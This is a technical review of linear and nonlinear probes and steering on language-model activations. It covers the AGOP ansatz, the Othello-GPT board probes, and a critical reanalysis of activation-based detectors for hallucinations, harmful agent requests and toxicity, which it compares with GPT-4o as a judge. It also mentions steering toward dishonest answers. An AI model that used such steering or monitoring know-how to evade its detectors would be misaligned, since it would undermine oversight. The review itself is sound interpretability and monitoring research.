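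Most of the support for the ansatz in nonlinear networks is experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed the correlation between the entries of WᵀW and those of the AGOP. In the first layer of networks trained to recognise four attributes in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling. Across the 121 tabular datasets, in networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation was above 0.85. The setup favoured the ansatz somewhat, because the researchers initialised the first layer's weights near zero and, for the tabular tasks, subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW.

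In a comparison more relevant to probes, they found that the top eigenvectors of the network's first-layer WᵀW and RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 on 12 CelebA tasks. The kernel and the network can evidently find nearly the same direction when one direction dominates and training data are plentiful.

The matrices in the image experiments are also easy to inspect because each diagonal entry corresponds to one pixel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses, with the first layer of one frozen at its starting values. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made fewer errors on new images, and the diagonal of its WᵀW formed a picture of glasses. Another network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its largest diagonal entries were around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered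 accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. The AGOP was therefore correct in highlighting the eyes, even though the network was trained to detect lipstick. A probe for a concept in a language model could likewise rely on something other than that concept.

### Limits of the ansatz

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which also uses an exponent of 1/2, notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1 and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

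Tansley and colleagues also give a counterexample in which no exponent works. Let f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. A network with one hidden unit per input represents f exactly, and its WᵀW is the identity matrix, which has the same eigenvalue in every direction. Each ReLU has slope 1 on half the inputs, and both do on a quarter of them, so the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its top direction is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3/4, compared with 1/4 for (1, −1)/√2.

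There are two main attempts to explain why the match is usually good. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, trace it to an alignment that gradient descent produces, and prove that the alignment occurs in specific high-dimensional settings. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) instead proposes a different formula, for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The idea is that at the end of training the penalty must exactly offset the average gradient of the loss. If *h* is the layer's input, ℓ the loss and λ the strength of the penalty, then λW equals minus the average of the loss's gradient with respect to *W*. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

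WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ₕℓ) hᵀ

This relation is exact, but it involves the gradients of the loss and the layer's inputs instead of the squared slopes of the output. Anyone who wants directions from a probe can compute the AGOP directly, even if both explanations are wrong.

### Black, white or empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written records of games. It has 8 layers with 512 activations each, and 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

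The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of moves, not the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal in just 0.01% of new positions. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. This version's error rate was 0.02%, so memory of whole games can't explain the performance.

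They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the last move. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only a little better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained model. Two-layer neural probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer, but never got below 25.4% on the untrained model. This comparison makes it unlikely that the neural probes were themselves computing the board from a list of moves, which is a concern whenever a flexible probe succeeds.

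A probe can detect information that a model does not use, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used the neural probe to edit the model's internal representation of the board.

1. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss between the probe's prediction and the new state.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and find the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations *a*.
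4. Replace *a* by *a* minus a small multiple of the gradient, and repeat for several steps.
5. Run the next layer on the edited activations, then edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

The fifth step matters because each later layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li, Hopkins and colleagues compared the model's top N predictions with those moves and counted both wrong predictions and missed legal moves. Over 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model evidently used the information the probe read. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

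### Mine, yours or empty

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same trained model with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the current player, instead of black or white. A disc that stays black is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

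| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Two-layer neural | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The new linear probe was slightly more accurate than the neural one, and it made editing simpler. To turn a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. For erasing a disc, the averages were 0.02 and 0.11. The model's attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and some of them drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's, which fits the new labels.

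The directions do not explain everything the model does. From about move 30, the model often gets every legal move right in an earlier layer than the layer where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Othello has remained a test case. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones, and treats models' ability to learn the rules as further support for an internal model of the game.

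### Why the linear colour probe failed

The following derivation simplifies the Othello case to one occupied square. Let *r* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be 1 if black is the current player and −1 if white is. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *rt* in all four possible cases.

| | Black is the current player (t = 1) | White is the current player (t = −1) |
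|---|---|---|
| Mine (r = 1) | Black (c = 1) | White (c = −1) |
| Yours (r = −1) | White (c = −1) | Black (c = 1) |

Suppose the layer stores both variables along perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, so that e₁ · a = r and e₂ · a = t. The colour is then f(a) = (e₁ · a)(e₂ · a), the same kind of product as in the constructed example, and its gradient is t e₁ + r e₂. If *r* and *t* both average 0 and are uncorrelated, then

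average gradient = E[t] e₁ + E[r] e₂ = 0

AGOP = E[t²] e₁e₁ᵀ + E[r²] e₂e₂ᵀ + E[rt] (e₁e₂ᵀ + e₂e₁ᵀ) = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

The average gradient is zero, but the AGOP keeps both directions with equal weight. The earlier link between the average gradient and the logistic weights assumed Gaussian activations, and *r* and *t* are not Gaussian, so that link can't establish that the linear probe fails here. The covariances can. The covariance of *c* with *r* is E[r²t] = E[t] = 0, and its covariance with *t* is E[rt²] = E[r] = 0, so logistic regression gives both variables zero weight.

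A linear readout on e₁ and e₂ fails for the same reason, so either the last step has to be nonlinear or the label has to change. With the label *r*, the single direction e₁ is enough.

The published accuracies fit this account fairly well. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on about 76.5% of squares (53% + 47%/2). The linear colour probe's best accuracy was 75.0% in Nanda and colleagues' tests and 79.6% in the original study. The original study's small excess over 76.5% may mean that the assumptions hold only approximately. Each move turns discs to the mover's colour, so *r* need not average 0, and when it doesn't, colour has some covariance with *t*.

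A neural probe that fits the colours need not return both directions, however. The labels fix the function only at the four combinations of *r* and *t*, and at those points

rt = ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) − 1

Two hidden units can therefore reproduce the colour exactly from the sum r + t. Their weight vectors and every gradient lie along e₁ + e₂, so the AGOP of this network has only that one direction, which mixes "mine or yours" with "who moves". Black discs have r + t = 2 or −2 and white discs have r + t = 0, so a linear readout fails here too. The AGOP describes the function that the probe learned, and several functions may fit the same labels.

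Adding up the AGOPs of the probes for different squares might have suggested the better labels. Each square has its own "mine or yours" direction, but all squares share the direction for *t*. If each probe learned the product, and the directions are perpendicular, the sum over 50 occupied squares would give the shared direction a weight of 50 and each of the others a weight of 1. The top eigenvector would then be the "who moves" direction. This follows from the algebra alone, since neither Othello study computed an AGOP.

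### When better labels can replace a nonlinear probe

The first Othello study took the accuracy gap between its linear and nonlinear probes as evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly. A label that combines two simpler variables can produce the same gap. If a nonlinear probe clearly beats a linear one, it is worth looking for such a combination before concluding that the concept has no linear direction.

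One test is to split the data into groups by a suspected second variable and fit a linear probe to each group. In Othello, colour equals *r* when black is the current player and −*r* when white is. The probes for the two groups should both work, with opposite weights. A single probe fails because pooling the groups cancels those weights.

The same thing could happen with text. Suppose half the prompts ask whether a statement is true and half ask whether it is false, and the label records whether the correct answer is "yes". The label is then the product of the statement's truth and the question's wording. In a layer that stores both variables but has not yet combined them, a linear probe for "yes" would do badly even if the layer had a linear direction for truth.

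Finding the right label can still take insight into the task. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as a case of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are the natural categories for a person looking at the board. They also point out that whether a representation is linear can depend on what one measures. If a model stores the square of a distance, that representation is linear for squared distance but nonlinear for distance. Relabelling won't always remove the gap, because a concept such as the day of the week may need two directions under any sensible label.

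### A gradient for each input

The gradient t e₁ + r e₂ also explains how the neural probe could edit colours without the better labels. Turning a disc black means moving the activations towards "mine" when black is the current player and towards "yours" when white is. No fixed vector along e₁ does both, but the gradient at each input has the right sign. The gradient also has a component along e₂, which could disturb the other squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues added a penalty for changing those squares, but it did not clearly help. The average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

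*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models with a method called K-Steering. The method trains one neural classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to recognise several tones or debating styles from a layer's activations. While the model generates text, K-Steering computes the classifier's gradient at the current activations and uses it to shift them, raising the scores of the wanted styles and lowering those of the unwanted ones. It computes a new direction for each input, whereas the AGOP averages over inputs to find directions that apply to all of them.

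Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, steering towards one, two or three styles at once. K-Steering scored higher than difference in means and a second baseline in every setting except one, which was a tie. The scores came from another classifier of the same design, applied to the final layer's activations. To check them, the researchers took the 15 cases where this classifier's scores differed most between K-Steering and difference in means, and had a language model judge the generated text. Its judgments matched the classifier's in 10 of the 15 cases. Random guessing would match at least that often about 15% of the time, so the check adds little evidence.

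*ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a training-free steering method, grants that K-Steering can capture richer structure than linear steering but objects that it requires a trained classifier tied to a fixed set of attributes. The per-input gradients are also harder to interpret, since K-Steering produces no single concept vector to examine.

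## Detecting hallucination, harm and falsehood in Llama and Gemma

The constructed example showed that RFM can find directions a logistic probe misses, but in Othello a linear probe with better labels worked without RFM. The main evidence on ordinary text comes from detection experiments that Beaglehole and colleagues published in February 2025, comparing RFM with linear and logistic regression on seven tasks. At a single layer, RFM beats a tuned linear probe in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. Its largest leads are over logistic regression, which they did not tune.

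The activations came from the instruction-tuned versions of three 2024 models: Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and, for three of the tasks, the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

### The seven tasks

| Task | What the detector decides | Examples per test | RFM directions per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Whether an answer to a question is false | 3,997 | 2 |
| HaluEval (general) | Whether a ChatGPT response to a user contains a hallucination | 2,254 | 2 |
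| FAVA | Whether a passage contains at least one hallucination | 100 | 3 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Which of six kinds of hallucination-prone query a prompt is | 50 | 6 |
| AgentHarm | Whether a request would be harmful for an AI agent to carry out | 352 | 2 |
| ToxicChat | Whether a user's message is toxic | Benchmark's own test set | 1 |
| TruthGen | Whether a statement is true | 474 | 2 |

The 352 for AgentHarm is an inference from the reported accuracies, which all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 352.

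The general HaluEval task tests transfer by training the layer predictors on about 8,000 question-and-answer prompts and having them classify ordinary ChatGPT responses, which are longer and more varied. The six classes in HaluEval-Wild are types of query that tend to produce hallucinations, such as requests that need complex reasoning or contain an error. This task involves no hallucinated text.

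Beaglehole and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 random splits of the data for FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, and over five for HaluEval, ToxicChat and TruthGen. The AgentHarm scores have no error bars because they come from the benchmark's single split.

The paper describes its error bars as standard deviations in one passage and as standard errors in the heading of a supplementary table. Their sizes fit standard deviations. The accuracy of a detector that is right 68% of the time varies by about 4.7 points between random samples of 100 examples, and the reported error bar for such a detector on FAVA is 4.0. Averaging over 20 splits is more precise than using one, but the FAVA splits all draw on the same 460 examples, so the average still has a sampling error of about 2 points.

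### How they trained the detectors

Beaglehole and colleagues ran RFM for eight rounds at each layer, or three on HaluEval-Wild. They tried all 30 combinations of six bandwidths between 0.2 and 1,000 and five ridge penalties between 0.001 and 10. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum directly to the 0/1 labels, they tried 11 ridge penalties between 0 and 10,000. They chose among these settings using a fifth of the training data, up to 256 examples.

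Beaglehole and colleagues did not run such a search for logistic regression. They used the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, which fix the strength of the penalty and stop training after 100 steps. When they used logistic regression to combine the layers, they raised the limit to 1,000 steps so that the fit would converge.

### One layer at a time

The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with each method at its best layer.

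| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.917 ± 0.006 | 0.922 ± 0.002 | **0.927 ± 0.002** |
| HaluEval (general) | **0.669 ± 0.007** | 0.617 ± 0.008 | 0.244 ± 0.014 |
| FAVA | **0.614 ± 0.033** | 0.603 ± 0.053 | 0.235 ± 0.064 |
| HaluEval-Wild | **0.674 ± 0.051** | 0.651 ± 0.060 | 0.658 ± 0.046 |
| AgentHarm | **0.814** | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat | 0.566 ± 0.054 | **0.648 ± 0.015** | 0.609 ± 0.018 |
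| TruthGen | 0.881 ± 0.010 | **0.887 ± 0.005** | 0.872 ± 0.004 |

On HaluEval, logistic regression was the most accurate at 92.8%, followed by linear regression at 92.0% and RFM at 91.6%. A plain linear probe is evidently enough when there are around 8,000 training examples and two clearly different kinds of answer. On the general responses the order was reversed, with RFM at 82.0%, linear regression at 78.6% and logistic regression at 71.0%.

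RFM also leads clearly on AgentHarm but comes last on ToxicChat, where its score varies far more between splits than the other methods' scores do. ToxicChat is the only task on which RFM kept a single direction, so RFM could not benefit there from returning several.

Results for Gemma-2-9B on the HaluEval tasks are similar. Logistic regression scores higher on the questions (90.9% against 89.4% for RFM), and RFM scores higher on the general responses (83.0% against 72.8%). But on AgentHarm both methods have an F1 of 0.736, so RFM's lead of 0.25 on that task in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the model.

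The FAVA scores are low for every method. When Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each passage contained a hallucination, its F1 was exactly 0 and its accuracy was 54.3%. It evidently never answered yes, so about 45.7% of the passages do contain one. A detector that flagged every passage would then get an F1 of 0.63, slightly more than RFM's 0.614. RFM's accuracy of 63.9% shows that it learned a little.

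### Joining the layers

For the aggregated versions, the first method in each column heading below supplies the directions at every layer, and the second makes the final prediction. The scores are again F1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | RFM, RFM | RFM, linear | Linear, RFM | Linear, linear | Logistic, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.939 ± 0.002 | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 0.930 ± 0.003 | 0.931 ± 0.001 | 0.934 ± 0.002 |
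| HaluEval (general) | 0.720 ± 0.004 | 0.721 ± 0.012 | 0.713 ± 0.008 | 0.711 ± 0.008 | 0.638 ± 0.009 |
| FAVA | 0.652 ± 0.049 | 0.652 ± 0.049 | 0.617 ± 0.063 | 0.620 ± 0.052 | 0.355 ± 0.058 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 0.628 ± 0.061 | 0.619 ± 0.077 | 0.650 ± 0.062 | 0.619 ± 0.077 | 0.650 ± 0.062 |
| AgentHarm | 0.689 | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| ToxicChat | 0.722 ± 0.010 | 0.645 ± 0.033 | 0.729 ± 0.016 | 0.687 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.012 |
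| TruthGen | 0.870 ± 0.009 | 0.890 ± 0.005 | 0.866 ± 0.010 | 0.884 ± 0.006 | 0.874 ± 0.007 |

One pair of entries on FAVA and two pairs on HaluEval-Wild are identical in this table, including their error bars. The accuracies for the same pairs also match to the last digit. Different methods are unlikely to agree so exactly over 20 random splits, so some of these figures are probably copying errors. The aggregated results for Llama-3.1-8B on these two tasks are therefore poor evidence for any of the methods.

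Combining the layers helps linear methods too. On the general responses, it raises the accuracy of linear regression from 78.6% to 84.0%. Replacing linear regression with RFM at each layer, while keeping the linear final predictor, adds only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when using a single layer. Most of the improvement over a single-layer linear probe therefore comes from the aggregation.

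Part of that improvement may come from adjusting the threshold rather than from using more layers. The final predictor trains on validation examples, which for this task are general responses, so an aggregated detector can adapt its threshold to the new kind of text, unlike a single-layer detector trained only on the questions. Logistic regression gains the most from aggregation here, with its F1 rising from 0.244 to 0.638, as expected if its threshold had been wrong. Testing a single-layer probe with its threshold refitted on the same validation examples would separate the two effects.

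Aggregation does not always help. On HaluEval-Wild with Gemma, it lowers the accuracy of linear regression from 65.4% to 55.8%. A linear predictor for six classes produces six scores per layer, and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the final predictor would have 252 inputs and only 250 validation examples to learn from. It can easily overfit the validation set.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the better choice of final predictor depends on the task. With RFM directions, a nonlinear final predictor scores 0.722 on ToxicChat and a linear one scores 0.645. On AgentHarm, which has far fewer labelled prompts to train on, the linear one scores 0.815 and the nonlinear one 0.689. As shown earlier, using a linear final predictor makes the whole method a linear probe on all the layers together, so its gains on HaluEval and AgentHarm come from better-chosen weights. The ToxicChat result may reflect a nonlinearity in how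 the layers combine, since linear directions with an RFM final predictor do just as well (0.729).

These comparisons omit a natural baseline, a single penalised linear probe fitted to the joined activations of all layers. All five versions first reduce each layer to a few numbers, and the baseline would show whether this two-stage procedure is itself an advantage.

### What the thresholds hide

Beaglehole and colleagues report no AUROC or other threshold-free score, so a low F1 could mean either a bad direction or a good direction with a badly placed threshold.

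Accuracy and F1 together contain enough information to tell these apart in some cases. Let *e* be the share of all examples that the detector gets wrong and *T* the share that it correctly flags. F1 equals 2T / (2T + e), and solving for *T* gives

T = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

If we also know the share of examples that have the concept, recall and precision follow.

About 33% of the general responses were probably hallucinated. LLM-Check, a hallucination detector from another group, classified 67.3% of them correctly, but its F1 was only 0.025. It must have flagged almost no hallucinated responses, so unless it was much worse than chance, about two thirds of the responses were sound. Li and colleagues found hallucinations in 19.5% of their 5,000 responses, but the share in this test set must be higher, because one aggregated detector correctly flagged 21% of the responses as hallucinated.

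With a share of 33%, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B imply the following.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, best layer | 71.0% | 0.244 | 14% | 87% |
| Linear, best layer | 78.6% | 0.617 | 52% | 75% |
| RFM, best layer | 82.0% | 0.669 | 55% | 85% |
| Logistic, all layers | 81.8% | 0.638 | 49% | 93% |
| Linear, all layers | 84.0% | 0.711 | 60% | 88% |
| RFM then linear, all layers | 84.6% | 0.721 | 60% | 90% |

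The single-layer logistic probe flagged only about 5% of the responses, although a third were hallucinated, and an estimated 87% of its flags were correct. That estimate is sensitive to the assumed share of hallucinated responses, and would fall to about 74% if the true share were 32%. The problem looks much more like a threshold that is too high than a useless direction. A lower threshold would have caught more hallucinations, but we can't tell without the underlying scores whether the probe would then have matched RFM.

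The evidence that RFM beats linear regression on this task is stronger. RFM correctly flagged more hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged fewer sound ones, whatever the true share of hallucinations. A different threshold alone could not explain both advantages.

The same check can be done with whole numbers for AgentHarm, whose scores are consistent with a test set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests. Each cell gives the number of harmful requests the single-layer detector caught, then the number of harmless requests it wrongly flagged.

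| Model | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 138 / 25 | 137 / 37 | 78 / 23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 147 / 23 | 113 / 49 | 110 / 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131 / 49 | 119 / 53 | 141 / 66 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, RFM and logistic regression raised almost the same number of false alarms, but RFM caught 60 more harmful requests. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, so logistic regression found a worse direction, possibly because of its default penalty. In Gemma, logistic regression caught more harmful requests than RFM but also raised more false alarms, so the two detectors may differ mainly in their thresholds.

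RFM beat linear regression on both counts in all three models. But the margin in Llama-3.1-8B is only 13 requests out of 352, or about 3.7 points, and each accuracy on a test set this size has a standard error of about 2 points.

The AgentHarm results also show that F1 can be misleading. LAT, an older method that finds a direction with PCA, had an F1 of 0.667 in Llama-3.1-8B, well above the logistic probe's 0.564. But LAT was close to useless as a detector, since it flagged about 331 of the 352 requests and had an accuracy of 52.0%.

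On ToxicChat, the threshold may have hurt RFM instead. The scores imply that at most about 8% of the messages are toxic. If the share is 7%, RFM caught 44% of the toxic messages and linear regression caught 54%, and about 80% of each detector's flags were correct. RFM therefore flagged fewer messages, and a lower threshold might have closed some of the 0.08 gap in F1. The two detectors differ by only 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

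### RFM against tuned linear regression

Beaglehole and colleagues tuned both RFM and linear regression on validation data, so linear regression is the fairer baseline. The next table gives RFM's accuracy minus linear regression's, in percentage points. In the last three columns, each method supplies directions at every layer and the final predictor is linear.

| Task | One layer: Llama 8B | One layer: Llama 70B | One layer: Gemma 9B | All layers: Llama 8B | All layers: Llama 70B | All layers: Gemma 9B |
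|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | −0.4 | – | +0.3 | +0.8 | – | +0.9 |
| HaluEval (general) | +3.4 | – | +3.9 | +0.6 | – | +1.6 |
| FAVA | +1.3 | – | +4.0 | omitted | – | +2.1 |
| HaluEval-Wild | +1.6 | – | +1.0 | omitted | – | +10.1 |
| AgentHarm | +3.7 | +17.0 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +6.0 |
| ToxicChat | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| TruthGen | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

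(The dashes mark combinations without results, and the two omitted entries involve the duplicated figures.)

At a single layer, RFM is ahead in 12 of 17 comparisons, with a median difference of 1.0 point. With all layers joined, it is ahead in 11 of 15, with a median difference of 0.8 points. Many of these differences are smaller than the error bars, and comparisons on the same task with different models aren't independent. But the pattern is too consistent to dismiss, especially on AgentHarm and the general responses.

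Of those two tasks, AgentHarm has few prompts to learn from, and the general responses are unlike the detector's training data. On HaluEval's own questions and on TruthGen, where the training data are plentiful and resemble the test data, RFM and linear regression perform almost equally well. This fits the idea that RFM helps mainly by estimating a direction better. It fits less well with the idea that these concepts depend on the activations in a strongly nonlinear way, which would give RFM an advantage on large datasets too.

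The 17-point lead over linear regression on AgentHarm in Llama-3.3-70B calls for caution. Linear regression scored 68.2% there, against 78.4% in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, although the other two methods improved with the larger model. With all the layers joined, linear regression reached 83.0% in the 70B model, only 1.1 points below RFM. The 70B model therefore contained the information in a form that linear regression could use, and the low single-layer score more likely reflects an unlucky choice of layer or ridge penalty.

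Beaglehole and colleagues point out that, among the methods that learn from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the winner on each of the four hallucination tasks used RFM. But four of the eight probe variants they compared use RFM. If all eight were equally good, the winner on every task would be a variant with RFM about once in 16 tries. The pattern also doesn't hold for Gemma, where logistic regression on all layers won on HaluEval and logistic regression on a single layer had the highest F1 on HaluEval-Wild.

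### GPT-4o as a judge

Developers can also detect hallucinations and harmful requests by asking another language model. Beaglehole and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o a short yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether an answer was factual. For HaluEval-Wild, they described the six classes in the prompt and asked for a number. The table compares GPT-4o with the best detector built on Llama-3.1-8B.

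| Task | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: F1 | Best detector: accuracy | Best detector: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 65.2% | 0.661 | 93.8% | 0.939 |
| FAVA | 66.9% | 0.660 | 68.4% | 0.652 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 46.2% | 0.404 | 70.2% | 0.674 |
| AgentHarm | 53.1% | 0.127 | 82.1% | 0.815 |
| ToxicChat | 95.0% | 0.544 | 96.2% | 0.729 |
| TruthGen | 90.4% | 0.899 | 88.9% | 0.890 |

The table leaves out the general HaluEval responses because GPT-4o's reported figures for them can't be trusted. They are identical to its figures for the HaluEval questions, including the error bars. On the questions, where half the answers are false, 65.2% and 0.661 correspond to a recall of about 68% and a precision of about 64%, which is plausible. On the general responses, the same figures would require GPT-4o to catch every hallucination and flag about half of the sound responses. The figures almost certainly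 belong to the questions, so there is no usable comparison with GPT-4o on the transfer task.

Another judge result is arithmetically impossible. When Gemma-2-9B itself judged TruthGen statements, its reported scores were 51.9% accuracy and an F1 of 0.887. F1 cannot exceed 0.69 at that accuracy, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

The trained detectors do better than GPT-4o in the other comparisons, except on TruthGen and, by F1, on FAVA. Even on TruthGen, the best detector with Llama-3.3-70B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, at 91.1%. Beaglehole and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have an advantage on this task because earlier OpenAI models wrote many of the statements.

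But the trained detectors also have an advantage on every task, because they were trained on labelled examples and GPT-4o was not. On HaluEval, a probe can learn any wording patterns that distinguish ChatGPT's deliberately false answers from the right ones. A detector for HaluEval-Wild can learn where the annotators drew the line between "complex reasoning" and "out-of-scope information", while GPT-4o has to guess from a short prompt.

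The AgentHarm result also suggests a problem with the question. GPT-4o's scores correspond to flagging only 13 of the 352 requests, 12 of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 280 when asked the same question, and Gemma flagged almost none. These large differences probably reflect how each model interpreted "harmful for an LLM agent to execute" more than its ability to recognise harm. A few labelled examples in the prompt would have made the comparison more informative.

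A detector trained for one task can still do better than a general method. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a small language model trained specifically on ToxicChat, reached an F1 of 0.772. The best activation-based detector for any of the three models, which used linear regression at both stages, reached 0.754. However, ToxicChat-T5-Large had to be trained as a separate model, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. Hazenoot (2026), in a Leiden thesis, describes monitoring with concept vectors as light enough to run on a single GPU within a minute.

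### The version in *Science*

A revised version appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026 as "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models". Its abstract claims that predictors built on concept representations monitor hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judge the outputs directly, which is a narrower claim about detection than the first version made. The abstract does not compare RFM with a linear probe for detecting these things. By the first version's figures, the claim would hold for most of the tasks even with linear regression at every stage. On HaluEval, linear regression on all layers is 92.9% accurate, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o.

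The research team also concludes more broadly that "the models know more than they express in responses", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*. Radhakrishnan similarly told MIT News that language models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed". The detection results offer some support. On HaluEval, Llama-3.1-8B classified 60.0% of the answers correctly when asked directly, while a probe on its activations classified 93.8% correctly.

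The gap is much smaller on TruthGen, which comes closest to testing plain factual knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B judged 89.7% of the statements correctly when asked, and the best probes on its activations judged 91.1% correctly. If the activations held much more factual information than the model's answers, the probes should have had a larger lead on this task. The larger gap on HaluEval could come from the wording of the false answers, which the probe could learn from thousands of examples.

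Two simple controls would help decide between these explanations. One is to train the same probes on a model with random weights, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues did for Othello. The other is to train a classifier on surface features such as answer length and word counts, without any language model. If either came close to 93.8% on HaluEval, the probe's success would be little evidence of what Llama has learned. The first version's results include neither control.

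## Changing model outputs with the directions found

A probe on Llama's activations could do well on HaluEval by picking up wording patterns that have no effect on what Llama writes. Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. Researchers push the activations along the direction while the model generates text and check whether the text changes as expected. In the Othello experiments, researchers did this with board positions, where the rules of the game determine the right answer. With ordinary text, someone has to judge whether the reply shows the intended change, such as sounding like Shakespeare or expressing a fear of snakes.

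In the largest comparison so far, RFM's directions steered better than those from linear and logistic regression. Its lead over difference in means, which involves no training, was much smaller. The choice of which token's activations to use mattered more than the choice of learner.

### Adding a concept vector

Beaglehole and colleagues take the top eigenvector of the AGOP at each layer ℓ as the concept vector c_ℓ. While the model runs, they replace the activations of every token *i* as follows:

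a_ℓᵢ → a_ℓᵢ + ε c_ℓ

The number ε is the control coefficient. A positive value pushes towards the concept and a negative value pushes away from it.

Adding εc_ℓ to the activation vector at layer ℓ raises its projection on c_ℓ by exactly ε, because c_ℓ has length 1. A logistic probe whose weights point along c_ℓ would therefore give a higher score after steering even if c_ℓ were a random direction, so we have to use the text the model writes, rather than that score, to judge whether steering worked.

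Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a concept vector added at layer 2 is still present at layer 32 unless the layers in between cancel it. If we steer 31 layers with ε = 0.5, the added vectors sum to a length of 15.5 when they all point the same way, but only 0.5 × √31 ≈ 2.8 when they are perpendicular to each other. The suitable ε also differs between models. For translation, Beaglehole and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 4 to 9 with Gemma-2-9B, probably because Gemma's activation vectors are longer.

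The sign of a direction matters more for steering than for detection, where the final predictor can correct a flipped sign by learning a negative weight. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the labels. They steer with only one direction per layer, so any advantage of RFM must come from a better top direction, not from returning several.

Adding a weighted sum of two concept vectors, ε(αc₁ + βc₂), steers the model towards both concepts at once. This raises the projection on c₁ by ε(α + β c₁ · c₂), so the concepts interfere unless their vectors are perpendicular. The formula works with vectors from any learner. The paper's examples include dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, but it gives no success rates for such combinations.

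### Rewriting Python as JavaScript

In the first version of the paper, the methods differ most clearly on computer code. Beaglehole and colleagues built prompts from solutions to programming exercises. Each prompt contained a request to translate code from Python, followed by the first half of the answer, which was in JavaScript for half of the prompts (label 1) and in Python for the rest (label 0). They extracted concept vectors from these prompts with RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, difference in means and PCA.

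The test prompt contained a Python program and asked for a different version that did the same thing. It didn't mention JavaScript, so the switch to that language had to come from the steering. A keyword count first rejected any output that didn't look more like JavaScript than Python. GPT-4o then rated the remaining translations from 1 to 5.

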